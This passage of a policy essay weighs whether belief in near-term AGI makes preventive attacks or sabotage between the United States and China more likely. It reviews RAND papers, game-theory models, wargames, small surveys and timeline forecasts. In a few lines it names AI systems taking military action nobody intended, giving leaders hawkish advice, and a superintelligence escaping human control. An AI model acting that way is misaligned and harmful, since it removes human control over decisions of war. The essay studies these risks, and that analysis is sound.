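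If American companies stay ahead, the finding implies that Washington is the more likely attacker. Some Americans want to win the race in order to be safe, but winning could put their own government under pressure to attack. That pressure might be brief and intense. Epoch AI estimates that American models are months ahead of China's, which suggests that a monopoly might last only months, leaving officials little time to decide whether to defend it.

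The revised study's abstract also separates war from attack. It describes the probability of *war* as low and preventive *attacks* as relatively more likely to be attempts to keep a monopoly, whereas the working paper's abstract used "war" in both places. An attack doesn't always start a war, as Israel's raids on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors showed, so even if war over AGI is unlikely, sabotage could be much more likely.

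### Why a major war seems unlikely

Burdette and Mueller wrote about the wider danger with Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, also of RAND, in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to RAND, the article describes these paths to war:

- AI gives a state large military or economic advantages, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
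- Leaders attack to stop a rival from gaining such advantages.
- AI makes war cheaper in lives and money, so leaders are readier to start one.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders try to distract their people with a foreign conflict.
- AI takes military action that nobody intended.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

Of the paths to escalation, preventive attack depends most directly on fear of a rival's AGI. Accidents and bad advice could come from the AI that armed forces already have, even if their leaders have never thought about AGI.

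The four analysts think none of these paths is likely to lead directly to a major war, because what has restrained leaders before is still in place. Leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit mistakes. Nuclear deterrence is probably the strongest of these restraints between the United States and China, since the others did not protect Iran.

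The article supports Burdette and Demelash's conclusion, but it is not independent confirmation, since Burdette is an author of both. Even if the article is right, AI could still make a war over Taiwan more likely or worse without directly starting one, and sabotage could damage several laboratories without leading to a major war.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two further reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over superintelligence. Policymakers have no experience of such a system and will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and eliminating a rival's AI programme may be impossible. The paper also warns that complacency about superintelligence, while making preventive war less likely, could lead governments to underestimate the risk of a superintelligence escaping human control.

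These reasons for doubt would not last equally long. Leaders' disbelief in imminent AGI could disappear after a single alarming demonstration, but the difficulty of destroying a rival's programme would still restrain a convinced leader who understood that difficulty.

Uncertainty about what AGI will do could also affect leaders in opposite ways. A RAND paper on preventive action, whose abstract appears in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, suggests that this uncertainty might strengthen the pressure to act, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

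### What the mathematical models include

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by RAND researchers, also models the race with game theory. Two identical countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by spending less effort on safety. Exactly one of them will build it. The winner gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AGI.

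Accelerating when the other country does not raises a country's expected gains by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than c, two cautious countries have no reason to accelerate, but two countries that are already racing have no reason to stop unless each trusts the other to stop too.

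Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, both race and each expects 50, when each could have expected 60 if both had held back. If c is 25, both can safely hold back if each trusts the other to do the same.

A second version of the model includes the expected date of AGI. The countries invest round after round, and each round passes without AGI with probability p. Let C be what each country earns in a round without AGI if both hold back, and F what a country earns if it accelerates alone. When each country has to choose one policy and keep to it, holding back is stable if

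((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The table applies this to the same illustrative numbers and shows how much more a country must earn in each round without AGI by holding back than it would by accelerating alone.

| Chance of AGI in each round | If the lead matters more than the danger (c = 10) | If the danger matters more than the lead (c = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | −1 |
| 50% | 6 | −9 |
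| 80% | 24 | −36 |

A negative figure means the countries hold back even if they would gain that much more in the meantime by accelerating. In this model, expecting AGI soon makes restraint harder for leaders who care most about being first, but easier for leaders who care most about avoiding a disaster.

This is useful evidence about racing but little evidence about attack, because neither country in the model can attack. Abraham and colleagues count instability between great powers as part of the shared cost c, which arises only when AGI arrives, so the model cannot represent a war that one country starts beforehand to prevent AGI. The model also gives both countries the same information and the same view of the risks, though Abraham and colleagues suggest that future work could add differing perceptions. Preventive attack depends heavily on such differences, for example when one government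 thinks it is losing a race that the other doesn't know it is winning.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a newer RAND paper, does include attack. It models the United States and China and finds that cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but that the dominant result of a single round is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition less stable. The two countries might cooperate under some conditions, but only when he includes the accumulating risk of misuse or loss of control.

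Root's result seems to contradict Burdette and Demelash, but mutual sabotage could stay below the level of war, as hacking between great powers usually has. A model of this kind also can't supply a probability, because it shows what rational players would do if its payoffs were right, not how often real governments face those payoffs.

### Advising a president in a simulated crisis

Exercises with human players can show how people reason when they have to choose. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants met under a simulated national security adviser and recommended what an imaginary American president should do. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. They then heard that a leading American company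 had crossed a threshold that it claimed was AGI and wanted direct government support.

Participants who thought that being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage argued for a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

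Participants disagreed about how much time the government had because they defined AGI differently. They also wanted officials to be able to check technical claims quickly, since both the Chinese schedule and the American company's announcement might have been wrong.

This fits the idea that the decisiveness belief makes people readier to take risks, but the exercise doesn't prove that it causes them to. The beliefs weren't randomly assigned, and participants who already favoured confrontation with China may have been quicker to accept that AGI would be decisive. Every run also began with a twelve-month deadline, so there was no comparison group with a distant date. "Aggressive" doesn't necessarily mean violent, as participants often recommended investment, looser energy rules and giving laboratories access to government data. Participants were advising an American president, so their choices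 aren't direct evidence of what Chinese leaders would do.

### Asking people whether they would order a strike

A small pilot experiment included a direct question about force. The 42 respondents came from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about advanced AI. All of them estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI in various ways over the next century. About half first imagined being the American president during a crisis in which a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and China was about to give it control of Chinese systems, including military ones. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike with all available capabilities.

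Of the respondents who read the scenario, 38 per cent authorised the strike. If 21 people read it, that is eight people, and a standard confidence interval is roughly 20 to 60 per cent even for similar members of the same channel. The result is almost no evidence of how the wider public would choose, and even weaker evidence of how presidents would.

The scenario also settled most of the questions that would divide a real government. Respondents were told that the danger was plausible, that no better intelligence would arrive in time and that every adviser favoured war. The scenario didn't mention Chinese nuclear retaliation. Most respondents still refused to strike, which is at least as interesting as the minority's support. No group considered a strike under a milder scenario, so the experiment can't show whether belief in imminent AGI increased support for a strike.

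Respondents who read the scenario also rated all four kinds of cooperation as more likely. For example, they put the chance of the two countries allowing inspections of each other's laboratories and data centres at 28 per cent on average, compared with 23 per cent in the other group. According to a combined test, differences this large would arise by chance 4 per cent of the time. In *mikko's shortform*, the forum user mikko describes two similar experiments on Americans, with 39 and 40 participants, one of which used a scenario about a pre-emptive strike on China. Neither experiment significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, but respondents, both liberal and conservative, already strongly supported it, leaving little room for an increase.

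None of these samples was large enough to detect a moderate effect. Suppose 20 per cent of people would authorise a strike if they expected AGI in twenty years and 30 per cent if they expected it in two. A study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level.

Larger surveys have asked related questions about leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that men and older people considered American dominance in AI more important than women and younger people did. Other survey research has found that Americans want their country to lead in AI and also favour governing it through partnerships between countries. People can want their country to lead without wanting it to attack a rival, so a survey about leadership is poor evidence of support for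 a strike.

The kind of attack may matter to the public as much as the reason for it. In an American experiment on hypothetical military strikes, the number of civilian deaths influenced respondents most. They also preferred cyberattacks to conventional strikes when the other details were the same. A government trying to stop a rival's AI project would probably meet less resistance at home if it used hackers than if it bombed a data centre.

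### How far players resemble leaders

A critique of human wargames in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine, applies to much of this evidence. Players' backgrounds produce biases that designers struggle to measure. Games also give players a strong bias towards action that real decision-makers don't have, because a player who recommends waiting has little left to do, while a president who waits can keep gathering information. Players know that nobody will die, and they usually have only hours, whereas Kennedy took days to decide during the Cuban missile crisis. These problems probably make games overstate how readily leaders would attack.

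Other differences could make games understate the danger. A real leader might fear losing office, or might face military officers who had spent months preparing a plan. Rumours and a falling stock market would add to the pressure. The leader might also believe secret reports that an outside expert would find weak.

A better method is to run games as laboratory experiments with many players. War on the Rocks describes Tantalus, a game built to study whether threats deter cyberattacks. Players choose an action before they receive any threats from other players, which helps researchers separate what a player wanted to do from the effect of being threatened. An AGI version could tell some players that AGI is two years away and others that it is twenty years away, and separately vary whether the first state to build it would have a lasting advantage. Researchers could then see whether the date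 matters by itself or only when players expect the advantage to last.

Even a perfect experiment on students or retired officials would be better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size among leaders in Beijing or Washington. If people in many countries became readier to attack when they expected AGI soon, it would be reasonable to think that leaders might react similarly. But we could not conclude that 38 per cent of presidents would order a strike just because 38 per cent of a sample did, since no sample includes the few people who would actually decide.

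### What "low" leaves open

People who warn of an attack often say only that it is possible. The OECD entry on Stokes's proposals, for example, classifies them as a hazard because they "could plausibly lead to severe harm", and notes that no harm has occurred. Burdette and Demelash call the likelihood "low", which is more informative but still covers a wide range. Many people would call an annual chance of war of either 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent low, but over a decade the first amounts to about a 1 per cent chance and the second to nearly 10 per cent.

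It is hard to distinguish between them using the historical record. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have been nuclear-armed rivals since 1949, and neither has openly attacked the other's nuclear programme. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability in each trial is below about 3/n. Seventy-seven years without such an attack are therefore compatible with an annual risk of up to about 4 per cent, even if we assume that the risk was the same every year and that AGI would not change it.

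The likelihood of covert attacks is even harder to estimate. Stuxnet did its damage before the public knew it existed. If a government were already sabotaging a rival's AI projects, the rival might blame the failures on faulty code. So the absence of known sabotage is much weaker evidence against covert attacks than the absence of missile strikes is against open ones.

Even small differences in the probability of war matter because the possible harm is so large. If a war between the United States and China would kill 100 million people, a 1 per cent chance of it amounts to an expected loss of a million lives. A policy that cut the chance to half a per cent would save 500,000 lives in expectation, although no survey or wargame is precise enough to distinguish the two probabilities.

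The same arithmetic can also mislead leaders if they count the small chance of catastrophe from waiting but leave out the small chance of catastrophe from attacking. Leaders who reason as Bush did about Iraq, treating an enormous possible loss as reason enough to attack, can make this mistake. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war may well be larger than the chance of catastrophe from waiting.

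## Does the danger of escalation justify doubting that AGI is near?

If the belief that AGI is near could help to start a war, whether leaders should be more sceptical depends on what scepticism means. A sceptic may think that AGI is not near, may play it down in public whatever they think in private, or may want stronger evidence before a government acts. An intelligence chief could expect AGI by 2028, tell the president so, and still advise against attacking anyone.

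### Thinking that AGI is not near

The danger of a belief is not evidence that the belief is false. A rumour that a dam is failing could cause a deadly stampede, but an engineer couldn't use that risk to judge whether the dam is cracked. The date of AGI depends on things like research methods, computing power and money, and none of these changes because a president might overreact to the news.

The danger of escalation justifies doubting that AGI is near only to the extent that a war could delay AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody attacks, and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack that would prevent it from arriving by then. The forecast should then fall from 50 to 49 per cent. Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely, so the correction is small.

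Some reasons for doubt have nothing to do with escalation. As Transformer points out, the AI companies that promote the idea of a race with China also gain from it. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, he published the MAIM proposal with Hendrycks and Schmidt. This kind of financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it isn't a reason to believe the opposite.

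Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. He had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, his results suggest discounting the companies' dates a little instead of ignoring them.

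In their Foreign Affairs essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give the right kind of reasons for doubting that AGI is near. They argue that the best language models still had many of the weaknesses seen in 2022, including shallow reasoning and no long-term memory, and that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, looked like a normal improvement. They add that nobody agrees on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the race ends. They want the United States to treat AI as a marathon, train public employees to use it and modernise the government's data systems.

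Horowitz and Kahn don't discuss preventive attack, sabotage or escalation in their essay. The cost in its title is that Washington might chase AGI and neglect the AI it already has, while other countries put theirs to better use. They also say that officials should keep thinking about AGI. Their argument does imply, though they don't say so, that if AI competition is a marathon, a state has less reason to attack a rival that is briefly ahead. But the essay doesn't support doubting AGI on the grounds that believing in it is dangerous.

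### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Much of the evidence since that essay points towards faster progress. On 5 November 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned the speed-up in the company's overall progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR's index counts tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain.

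Forecasters who already expected AGI to arrive soon have moved their dates closer. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Its forecasters see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The blogger thezvi, who quotes these forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance that an AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 is a little under half.

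Other forecasts give much later dates or are much vaguer. Lee (2026) compares two of them in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. It surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026, and their median date was 2050. The panel answered before METR's report, and Todd's results suggest that such panels tend to underestimate the pace of progress.

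Researchers' opinions are also hard to reconcile. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI or contributed to such work, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22 per cent said AGI already exists, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five. Yet 52 per cent thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent must have thought this while also saying that AGI exists or will within five years. The sample is small and may not be representative.

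The fast forecasts have also shifted by years within a few months. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR's report, Lifland moved his date for the more demanding milestone of an AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a government that planned an attack around one of these dates might have found a few months later that the date had moved by years.

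The evidence justifies taking seriously the possibility that AI will be able to do most research and office work before 2030, but it is too weak to support confidence that AGI will arrive next year or that it is decades away.

### Playing AGI down in public

In his newsletter, Jack Clark describes a dilemma for people who advise on AI policy. They can fully inform policymakers of how much powerful AI might change the world, or they can mostly avoid the subject and hope the machines bring stability when they arrive. Clark says most people would immediately choose to inform them, but he thinks that answer is open to challenge. If the RAND analysts are right about which beliefs lead to attack, an adviser who convinces a president of AGI's power could make an attack more likely.

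The case for silence depends on whether the silence would last. Suppose that briefing leaders openly brings a 2 per cent chance of an attack, while keeping quiet brings a 0.5 per cent chance if leaders never become alarmed and a 5 per cent chance if they suddenly learn the truth during a crisis, with no time to think. With these illustrative numbers, silence is safer only if the chance that it lasts is more than two-thirds.

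It is already largely too late to keep the idea of imminent AGI out of public debate. In a September 2024 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal called AGI "here and now" and mentioned forecasts of one to three years. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill requiring the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI. On 19 November 2026 Defense One, a website for people who work on American defence, published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Officials in Beijing can read the same headlines. An adviser who stays quiet now mostly leaves the subject to journalists, lobbyists and companies.

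Playing AGI down could also destroy leaders' trust in experts. In a crisis, experts would have to persuade a frightened president that a rival's AGI could not find every missile submarine, or that a strike on the rival's data centres would delay it only briefly. A president who had just discovered that the same experts had been hiding how fast AI was improving would have little reason to believe them.

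Even truthful reassurance can fail if nobody can check it. In October 1957, days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions by "one iota". Secret reconnaissance flights later gave him good grounds to doubt that the Soviets were far ahead in missiles, but he would not publish the photographs, and many Americans thought he was complacent. Eisenhower was largely right and still failed to reassure many Americans, so an adviser whose reassurances were false should expect to do worse.

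Clark's two options leave out what else an adviser says. Telling a president only that AGI is two years away is probably the most dangerous briefing, because the president may fill in the rest from films or companies' advertisements. A full briefing would also cover whether AGI would be decisive, whether a lead would last and what an attack would achieve. Leaders may still remember only the frightening part, but advisers can repeat the rest. Advisers who agree not to discuss a leader's beliefs about AGI lose the chance to correct them.

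Clark does not say which option he prefers. In the same issue he praises the clarity of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that smarter-than-human AI would doom humanity, and writes that "people should say what they think". He is more optimistic than the book, so he was praising candour from people he disagrees with. He also helps to run a company that sells AI and lobbies on it, which is one reason governments need their own advisers.

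### The danger of a long, unclear approach

Sarah Kreps gives another argument against keeping quiet. In her chapter of Kreps et al., she says she thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields, and assumes it is 15 to 30 years away, though systems with some of its abilities may come sooner.

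Uncertainty about rivals makes the security dilemma worse in that zone, and companies may take steps their governments did not choose. The longer this lasts, the more chances there are for a disastrous mistake. Kreps warns against a limbo in which everyone expects powerful AI but "no one wants to plan for it openly".

She therefore wants progress to be quick and visible, though she doesn't insist that companies release their models. She also expects AGI to reduce misunderstanding. It could forecast how a blockade would affect politics in each country, or how likely a small conflict was to spread. If rival governments built their own simulations but tested them in similar ways, they might reach similar forecasts and misread each other less often. She admits that governments could trust faulty forecasts too much, and that errors could build up and cause escalation.

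Speed reduces the chance of an attack only if it doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Suppose a slow approach takes ten years, with a 0.5 per cent chance of an attack each year, or about 5 per cent in total. If a faster race took two years but raised the annual chance to 3 per cent, the total would be about 6 per cent. The faster race would be safer only if it raised the annual risk less than fivefold. Brundage, who expects speed to cause accidents and crises, would doubt that the increase would be that small.

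Recent events at Anthropic support Kreps's worry about secrecy and suggest that speed makes the problem worse. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so a foreign government that closely followed the published scores could have missed it.

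METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company let METR see those models, then removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the evidence was commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. His reason is sensible, but it means that companies have more to hide as their AI research speeds up. Kreps's argument requires both speed and openness, which are hard to combine in a competitive race.

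Her argument also depends on her timeline for AGI. A faster approach could remove many years of uncertainty if AGI is 20 years away, but little if it is two years away. With two years left, the useful part of her advice is to make progress easier for rivals to see.

### Asking for more proof before acting

The danger of escalation is a good reason to demand more proof before doing something irreversible. In the worked example of a government deciding whether to attack, attacking halved a possible loss of 100 but brought an expected loss of 20, so it made sense only if leaders were more than 40 per cent sure that a rival would get a decisive AGI first. If escalation raised the expected loss from attacking to 45, they would have to be more than 90 per cent sure. If it raised that loss to 50 or more, no amount of evidence would justify an attack.

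The danger of escalation means leaders need to be more confident that a rival is close to AGI before they attack, but it doesn't change how confident they are. A president can think there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival will soon build AGI and still refuse to attack because 60 per cent is too low. Lowering the estimate to prevent an attack would distort every other decision that depends on it, such as how quickly to improve security at laboratories.

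Different actions need different amounts of evidence. A government can pay for better measurements, protect its networks or open talks with a rival on fairly weak evidence, because it can stop if the evidence changes. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for such precautions on the grounds that uncertainty about AGI does not excuse policymakers from preparing for the worst outcomes. An embargo needs more evidence, since lifting it would not undo the distrust it caused, and destroying a nuclear-armed rival's data centres needs the most.

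METR's work shows how hard it is to get good proof. Its researchers had Anthropic's cooperation, internal data and interviews with staff, and they still could not say whether progress had sped up by a third or tripled. A spy in a hostile laboratory would usually know less and might pick up the wrong evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A foreign agency that read only the polls could have told its government that Anthropic's progress was 12 times as fast as before.

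People who expect AGI to be decisive may be right that clear proof would come too late, since a rival could go from ambiguous signs to an overwhelming lead in a few months. But this reasoning would justify an attack on weak evidence every year, by either side, against any programme that looked serious. Similar reasoning led the United States to invade Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Leaders who fear being too late can prepare less drastic responses, so that waiting for proof doesn't leave them helpless.

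### What goes wrong in each case

Leaders cannot choose whether AGI is near, and they may be wrong about it in either direction. The table gives the worst mistake they might make in each case.

| | Leaders are convinced that AGI is near | Leaders are not convinced |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI is near** | They assume that it will also be decisive, and attack or rush an unsafe system into use. | They prepare nothing, then learn the truth in a crisis and panic. |
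| **AGI is not near** | They start a war to stop something that was years away or would never have come. | They neglect the AI that already exists, and don't notice when the situation changes. |

A war over a false alarm is the worst mistake of the four, because it brings all the harm of an attack and prevents nothing, so playing AGI down can seem responsible. But leaders who wrongly doubt that AGI is near are not safe either, because they can suddenly become convinced and would then face the dangers in the top left of the table without having planned for them.

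Public scepticism protects leaders only if AGI is not near, and nobody knows whether it is. Requiring strong evidence before using force protects them either way, as long as they also prepare. Thezvi thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop summary, similarly concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

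A government that prepares for both has to accept that, if AGI doesn't arrive, it will have spent money on security, monitoring and exercises it did not need yet, though it would probably need much of the security anyway, because criminals and spies already attack AI companies.

### Accepting that AGI may be near but doubting that it is decisive

A leader can accept the recent evidence that AGI may arrive within a few years and still doubt that it would let one country dominate the rest. In the example of the alarmed leaders, this narrower doubt alone was enough to stop them from attacking.

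The main reason for this doubt is that a state would still have to convert AGI into wealth and power, as Jacob Stokes points out in his CNAS study. He wants to "inject some realism" into the debate by looking for the limits of each way AGI could shift power.

An AI could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI while costing five times as much as the professional it matched. A government that owned such a system would still find it cheaper to hire people for many jobs. It might pay the extra for speed or secrecy, and the cost would probably fall, but its economy would not take off the day it built AGI.

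Countries also have to turn new weapons into military strength. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the United States and Japan had stronger carrier forces. Inventing the carrier mattered less than building many, training pilots and working out how to use them. Horowitz and Kahn make the same point with the combustion engine. A German invented it in 1876, but Ford, an American company, was the first to dominate the car market, because of how it made cars.

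Several other analysts doubt that one country can win the AI race outright. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including races to adopt AI in the armed forces and in the wider economy. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* concludes that neither country can achieve true technological dominance. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to the existing security landscape, as earlier non-weapon innovations did. A Lawfare article argues that an American lead is useful but that talk of a race presents marginal benefits as absolute necessities.

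Some evidence also suggests that leads are short. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three, even as Washington tightened its export controls. But the gap between public models may understate the American lead, since American companies keep their best models to themselves.

The atomic bomb is a reason not to rely too much on new technology being slow to convert into military power. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test. It could do this because it had already spent years preparing aircraft and crews, and because the bomb needed to do only one thing. An AGI that was good at breaking into computer networks might be usable just as quickly, since it would need no factory.

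### Whether self-improving AI would be different

The best reply to this narrower scepticism is that no earlier technology helped to invent its own successor. METR estimates that most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from AI, which suggests that AI has begun to do something like this, though people still direct the research.

A simple model shows why a short lead might matter. Suppose that AI doubles the pace of a leading laboratory's research every year, and that a rival follows the same path six months behind. When the leader is working at twice its original pace, its lead equals about ten months of progress at the original pace. Two years later, at eight times the original pace, the lead equals about 3.4 years of such progress. The gap in ability has become very large, even though the rival is still only six months behind.

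Self-improving AI might also do much of the work of turning its abilities into military power. It could write the software that connects it to existing weapons, design cheaper factories and train the people who use it. If so, the decades that electricity and engines took to spread would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

The lead may not grow so smoothly. Research needs chips and experiments as well as ideas. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding and changed its view of the obstacles several times during the investigation. The pace may not keep doubling. A rival could also steal the leader's models and skip part of their development. Even a lead worth several years of progress might not give the leader more usable power, and Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed state could still deter an enemy that had AGI.

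These doubts do not rule out a decisive lead, so the view that AGI is near but not decisive is not an established fact. Leaders who relied on it completely might neglect their own defences or overlook the danger that people could lose control of a powerful system. That danger does not depend on whether AGI makes one country dominant.

But the narrower scepticism can justify holding back even when leaders are not certain of it. The alarmed leaders in the example are 90 per cent sure that AGI is near and 80 per cent sure that the rival would get it first. If they expect a loss of 20 from attacking, they should attack only if they also think AGI is more than about 56 per cent likely to be decisive. If news of faster AI research raised that probability from 10 to 40 per cent, they should still hold back. If they expected a loss of 40 from attacking, they should hold back even if certain that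 AGI would be decisive.

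## If AGI may be near, which policies make an attack less likely?

Leaders considering an attack on a rival's AI programme weigh how much they fear the programme's success, how likely the attack is to work and what they would lose by attacking. A government that fears such an attack can try to influence all three, and many ways of doing so make sense whether AGI is two years away or twenty.

Karl Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, sorts the options for preventing an attack into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack less likely to succeed, "threaten and respond" makes the consequences worse for the attacker, and "reassure and reward" makes leaving the rival alone more attractive. He writes mainly about the United States and China deterring each other, but thinks the approaches also apply to other states and to AI companies that might attack their competitors.

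### Making an attack less likely to succeed

A government can protect its AI industry by intercepting attacks, hiding or strengthening important sites, or spreading the work so that no single loss would cripple the industry. Mueller notes that different threats require different kinds of strengthening. Concrete may protect a data centre from a missile, but it won't stop a hacker or someone who bribes or kills a researcher.

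Defences, unlike threats and promises, are already in place, so they do not depend on what a rival believes about the future. In the worked example of the alarmed leaders, an attack would remove half of the danger they feared. That was worth 31 to them, against an expected loss of 20. If better defences reduced the share removed to 30 per cent, the attack would be worth about 18, and they would hold back.

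Protection burdens the defender before any attack happens, though, partly by slowing its own AI work with security checks and duplicated equipment. A government that expects to gain a great deal from being first will find this delay especially hard to accept. An attacker can also choose the weakest point. If a laboratory's owner closes nine of ten ways to damage it, a capable attacker may succeed almost as often as before. Mueller therefore recommends that friendly teams play the attacker, since the most serious weaknesses may not be the obvious ones.

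The size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to cripple, but private companies own most of it and may resist expensive precautions they consider unnecessary. Spreading the industry across more sites would also make secrets harder to keep, because each additional site gives spies more people to recruit.

Mueller's first approach includes "preempt" because a government could also protect itself by destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. He warns that the United States or China could start a major war this way. Preempting is itself a form of preventive attack, so a government that adopted it would create the danger it wanted to avoid.

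### Preparing to live with a rival's AGI

Frelinger and Mueller propose a broader form of protection in their AGI Rideout strategy. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops and to leave American leaders as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons quickly. They draw on the Cold War, when nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack made the rivalry more stable by leaving each side less to gain from striking first.

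This strategy could make an attack by either side less likely. A rival would have less chance of crippling American AI, and American leaders would have less reason to attack a rival's AGI because they would fear it less.

*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an unsigned blog review of the strategy, lists five assumptions behind an American sprint to AGI: that America gets there first, that the benefits come quickly, that rivals do not attack in the meantime, that the advantage lasts, and that society can cope with the disruption. Each may be plausible, but a sprint needs all of them to be true. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent.

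Frelinger and Mueller want to create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The reviewer finds the second proposal contradictory, because they criticise MAIM for assuming that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet rely on the new centre to spot dangerous uses of AI early enough to counter them. These tasks differ more than the objection allows, because a new missile or drone has to leave the laboratory for testing and manufacture, where spies and satellites may see it. The objection is stronger for cyberweapons, which may show no outward sign until someone uses them.

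Rapid self-improvement is a more serious problem. If a rival's AI produced new weapons faster than the United States could develop countermeasures, resilience might only postpone defeat. In the earlier example of a laboratory that doubled its pace of research every year, a six-month lead came to equal more than three years of progress at the original pace. A programme that needed two years to counter each new weapon would struggle to keep up with such a rival, although it might still protect the forces that matter most for deterrence.

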